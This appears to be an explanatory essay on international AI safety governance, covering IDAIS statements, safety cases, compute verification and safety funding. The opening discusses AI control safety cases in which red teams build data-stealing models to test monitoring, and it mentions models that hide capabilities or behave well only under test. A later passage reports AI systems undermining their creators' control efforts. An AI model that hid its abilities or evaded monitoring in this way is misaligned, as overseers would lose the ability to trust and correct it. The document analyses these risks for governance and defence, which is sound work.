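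*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) considers in more detail how an AI company could show that an agent working inside it will not leak sensitive information. The company assumes the worst about the agent's intentions. A red team, whose job is to attack the company's own defences, builds models that deliberately try to steal the data, and the company measures how often its monitoring stops them. The argument depends on whether the red team has drawn out the model's full ability, whether the defences work at least as well in real use, and whether the company extrapolates cautiously from the results. The approach is a good answer to a model that behaves well only under test, because it does not rely on good behaviour, but it is weaker against a model that can hide its abilities from the red team or is cleverer than the red team.

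The strongest doubts are about putting numbers on confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to attach confidence levels to an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They found this difficult, although trying improved the argument. Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on ten separate claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the developer can guarantee only 90% confidence in the whole, which is hardly "high-confidence" when the risk is a global catastrophe.

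*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists system safety assessment and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as research areas.

The objection therefore seems right about today's science, but it does not show that the proposal is wrong. Someone who believes that a model could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody can show otherwise, has a reason to keep it off the market. The objection does show how strict the proposal is. Read literally, the proposal stops the release of every model above the thresholds until the science improves. The signatories never say this, nor do they say what a regulator should do with an honest but incomplete case. In practice regulators would be under great pressure to accept such a case, and the weakest one they accepted would become the effective standard.

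### From Shanghai to London

IDAIS returned to the subject in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, focusing mainly on deception. The participants wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI notes that earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks largely as future ones. The signatories included Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

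The Venice statement asked governments to require safety evaluations, red-teaming, and monitoring before and after release. It also called for research on "safe-by-design" systems, in which engineers would build in safety from the start instead of adding protections later. If that research succeeds, safety cases will be much easier to write.

The Shanghai statement also calls for global, verifiable red lines. These concern actions that AI must never take, while most of the earlier Beijing lines concern what a system is able to do. The change is probably sensible, because outsiders can observe an action more easily than an ability, and a ban on abilities becomes awkward once companies are selling models that have them. But it also gives up some protection, because it may be too late to stop a system once it acts.

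Two months later, campaigners presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It covers a far wider range of dangers than the Beijing list, including mass unemployment, for which it is hard to imagine a red line that a laboratory could test.

Governments have been slow to respond. According to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), more than 27 heads of state and government signed a call in September 2026 for AI to remain under human control. But in the same document, civil-society groups were still asking states to open negotiations on international thresholds, three months before the deadline. The groups also wanted developers to demonstrate the safety of systems they use only internally, and auditors rather than companies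 to decide what to test. FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the Venice statement, is one of the organisations behind the 2026 statement.

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement, which is narrower and more urgent than the one from Venice. The participants warned that within a year, criminals and other non-state actors with very few resources would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They said these rules should rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

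Instead of a safety case, the London participants proposed a delay before release, which would give trusted defenders time to use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use it. Because nobody has to prove that the model is safe, a delay is easier to put into practice than the Venice proposal. It suits dangers that people can patch, but would do much less about a model that escapes human control. The participants thought delays especially important for models that anyone can download, since a developer cannot take them back. For biology, they proposed graded oversight like laboratory safety levels, with the authorities getting early access to the most worrying systems.

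Anthropic had done something similar on its own ten days before the meeting, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit unknown software weaknesses, which was the reason for the restriction, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports.

Bengio has since returned to the stricter demand, telling the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that developers should have to prove a system's safety to independent experts before training it and again before deploying it. He also called for licences and compulsory liability insurance, according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

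### Rules and practice in 2026

The closest thing to the Venice framework is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting for the most capable models. Developers who sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it in Europe. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is in effect a safety case, but the code does not demand high confidence. Signatories do not have to wait for the office to approve the report, and Meta refused to sign the code.

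Twelve companies also published or updated their own frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *Second key update* from Australia's Department of Industry. It adds that implementation is mixed and that outsiders find the commitments hard to verify. The Venice signatories wanted to build on such policies and harmonise them. There are now more of these policies, but each company still chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

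The United States has stronger powers but vaguer standards. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The US government can thus force a company to withdraw a model, a power that the Venice signatories only tentatively suggested. But The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers cannot easily write safety cases for an undisclosed standard, and foreign regulators cannot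 recognise one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more open arrangement. A law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan goes further than the Venice statement by covering a company's internal use of its models. But it puts less of the burden of proof on developers, because the government would have to step in to stop a project, while under the strictest Venice option a developer could not continue until experts had approved its safety case. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Amodei does have a commercial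 interest in the details, although independent approval of safety cases would give a company less control over the outcome than rules it had helped to write.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the models had clearly passed any sensible early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network in April, so a very serious capability followed a plausible warning by less than eight months, and international negotiators rarely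 reach agreement that quickly.

Whether the models also crossed a red line depends on which IDAIS wording is used. Under the Beijing text, the ability to carry out a seriously damaging attack is enough. The result comes close to showing that ability, though a real company would have defenders. Under the Shanghai wording, breaking into a simulated network that the institute had set up is not a forbidden action.

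OpenAI had given both models a "Critical" cyber rating and had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published its result. Under the Venice proposal, OpenAI would have needed a safety case before releasing the model. Since the model can plainly do the damage, OpenAI would have had to base that case on the safeguards. It would have had to show that they hold against users who spend weeks looking for a way around them, and that nobody could steal the model and run it without them.

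## Independent research and ways to verify safety claims

If OpenAI wrote such a safety case, someone outside the company would have to check it. Under the third Venice proposal, states, philanthropists, companies and experts would set up several Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for the research that makes this possible. Some of the money would go to basic safety research, and some to methods that let a government check a claim without learning the secrets behind it.

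The signatories want this research to be independent and international. A scientist who tests her employer's safeguards has a reason to find that they work. Rival governments have a worse problem, because a checking device built by one side alone could contain a hidden flaw that lets that side's companies cheat. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that joint development would make both sides more willing to trust the result. They suggest publishing the designs and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. In their summary, the signatories name only governments and philanthropists as funders, to protect independence, but in the longer text they add corporations.

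### How much money, and whose

IDAIS says the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. Some of the same scientists had earlier proposed a specific share. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safe and ethical use, TIME reported. Yao, Xue Lan and Hadfield were among its 24 authors. The vaguer phrase was probably easier to sign, but it sets no clear minimum for judging whether a government has spent enough.

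The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of the field's main donors, gives rough figures for philanthropy that add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. The signatories wanted a "wide range" of funders, but the 2026 money is concentrated. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Another $250 million is due from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

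Government spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that it overtook philanthropy around 2023, but philanthropists have increased their giving a great deal since then. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, total AI investment this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, or very roughly $500 billion. Most of that goes to chips and buildings. If only a tenth is research and development, and governments match the philanthropists dollar for dollar, safety would receive $3.6 billion out of $50 billion, or about 7%. A one-third share would be nearly $17 billion. The estimate leaves out companies' own safety teams, which the 2023 authors would have counted, because those teams are not independent.

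Two existing funds resemble the Venice design but are far smaller. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international funding coalition. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR joined it with $1 million, which gives four projects up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). AI developers and philanthropists started the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

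### Checking a developer

The signatories name three ways to verify safety claims: outside auditors, software audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They would first have governments use these to check whether a developer's test results are genuine and its promised safeguards are in place.

Auditors with the access that the signatories want can repeat some of a company's tests and try to get past its safeguards. The government receives only their conclusions, so only the auditors learn the company's secrets. The company could still cheat by showing the auditors one model and selling another, or by switching on a safeguard only for the audit.

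A good audit trail makes it harder for a developer to test one model and sell another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The string reveals nothing about the file, but any change to the file would produce a different string. If a developer records the string for the model it tested, an auditor can later confirm that the model on sale is the same one. A match does not show that the test was good, and a developer that controls the recording software can leave out a test that went badly.

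The chip-based approach is meant for tests in which both the government and the developer have secrets to protect. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, but a government that keeps its questions secret may not be allowed access to the model. Some AI chips offer "confidential computing", which runs an agreed program on encrypted data from both sides and releases only the result. The government supplies its questions, the company supplies its model, and the program returns a signed "pass" or "fail". Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the UK institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They also expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

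### Checking another state

A government can fine a developer that refuses inspection, but it has no such power over a rival state. That state may also help its companies cheat, and it has more to hide than a developer does. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre also learn where it is and how it is guarded. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared exposing the apparatus that kept him in power.

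One proposed solution is a neutral data centre that both states would build and guard together. Each state would record cryptographic commitments for all the work its AI chips do. It would later send the underlying code and data, encrypted, to the neutral site, where software would check them against the agreed rules and release only whether the work complied. Neither state could take the data out. Both states' secrets would then depend on the security of a single building, which would be a major target for intelligence services.

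Chip features are less useful for verification between states than within one. China would have to trust features in American chips, and the United States would have to trust those in Huawei's. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and new features take years to spread. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices that record the traffic between chips. Factories could make these with older technology that both sides can inspect, perhaps after only months of focused work. That timeline now looks optimistic, since nearly a year later *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) was still proposing a schematic design for such a device.

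### An example: "no training run above this size"

Suppose a state declares that nobody on its territory carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations last year. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A run of the forbidden size would therefore take:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

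The state also declares five data centres with 20,000 such chips each. Inspectors can visit and confirm the number, but they can't tell by looking at a chip what it is calculating. Over a year the five sites provide 36.5 million chip-days, enough for twelve forbidden runs. Because developers can split a run among several sites, inspectors have to account for more than 92% of the total chip time. If every run had to stay within one site, they would need to account for a little over 60% at each.

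Inspectors could do much of this accounting with audit trails. Suppose the state disguises the forbidden run as 1,000 ordinary jobs, and inspectors rerun a random 1% of the logged jobs. The chance that they miss every disguised job is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If they recognise only one in ten of the disguised jobs they rerun, the chance of missing the run rises to 0.999^1000, about 37%. Recognition is difficult because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns, a state controlling its data centres could blur the line between training a model and running a finished one for users.

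The state could also leave the run out of the logs. Power meters might expose this, since a chip that is supposedly idle should not draw full power. A count of operations, made and signed by the chip itself, would be better evidence. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which ranks twenty mechanisms by feasibility, places such counters among those still in development. The mechanisms governments can deploy now are mostly monitoring tools, such as records from cloud companies and measurements of power use.

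All three routes miss chips that the state never declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those, if each were as fast as an H100, could complete the forbidden run in under ten months.

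The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would need and how visible Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to be. The lower limit of 10^24 comes from a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| H100s at the site | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
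| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | A huge site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 days | Unusually large cooling plant, visible to satellites unless the state hides it |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 79 years | 289 days | A 12-metre container |

A single site would have to be fairly conspicuous to finish a run at the higher limit within a year, but a state could complete a run at the lower limit in a building that looks like a supermarket. Ten such buildings working together could also complete the larger run. The figure of 10,000 chips for reliable satellite detection is based on only one open-source study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, and a deliberately hidden site may be harder to detect than the study assumes.

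Finding undeclared chips depends largely on methods that the Venice signatories do not list. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes fairly quickly, but a small and loyal team might evade them. Tracking new chips from the factory would also help, because inspectors would then need to search for hidden stocks only once, when a state joins.

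For now, an inspector could conclude at most that no forbidden run seems to have taken place in the data centres she knows about. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get around chip-based and device-based checks until research advances substantially. Both groups were writing in July 2025, and work in 2026 has done more to improve the designs than to put them into use.

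### Can states keep safety apart from rivalry?

Cooperating on safety while competing over capabilities is difficult because much research advances both. For example, one common safety technique, training a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly, also makes the model more useful. Tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. Joint projects also give each side's engineers a chance to plant a back door in shared equipment.

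Bucknall and colleagues accept these dangers but argue that they vary by topic. They think rivals can work together more safely on verification methods and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. For example, a rival would learn almost nothing about training a better model from a method for proving how much computing a training run used. This ranking is a judgement by people who favour cooperation. Two of them work for SAIF, which runs IDAIS, and Bengio is another co-author. The distinction is still persuasive, but it creates a problem for the Venice programme, because regulators would have to share evaluations, one of the two riskier areas, to recognise one another's safety cases.

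American and Chinese scientists already cooperate on AI safety. Since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The Singapore Consensus has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They call research on managing AI's risks an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". That exception covers model weights, training methods and chip designs, and a thorough check on another state would involve all three.

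Countries can also use verification technology against their rivals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing the technology through American export controls and using it later for international agreements. One method locates a chip by measuring how quickly it answers trusted servers. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a fast reply proves that the chip is near. The plan gives a government a reason to pay for the technology now, but Chinese officials are unlikely to accept that a device used to enforce American export bans is a neutral way to build trust.

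### The arms-control precedent

The signatories close by recalling that trusted verification methods have let states make agreements before, despite geopolitical tensions. They give no examples, but Harack and colleagues write that new ways of checking missiles helped make possible the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. States also refused to agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades, probably longer than AI negotiators will have.

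An inspector who finds a banned missile has found a violation, but finding an AI chip doesn't show one, because the same chip can serve a company's customers or train a forbidden model. Biology is a closer parallel to AI, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective inspections would have exposed the biotechnology industry's trade secrets. Harack and colleagues acknowledge a pessimistic reading of the history of arms control, in which states have never seriously restrained a military technology that mattered to them and had no substitute.

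AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because very few companies can make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore watch a few places, though a smaller share of the world's chips would pass through them if China expanded its own production. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous model requires, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely, and think verification should instead delay it to allow time to prepare defences.

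George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told senators in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", and that the missile treaty's checks were good enough. He could accept some uncertainty because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads. With AI, a single hidden training run might produce the system the other side had signed the agreement to prevent.
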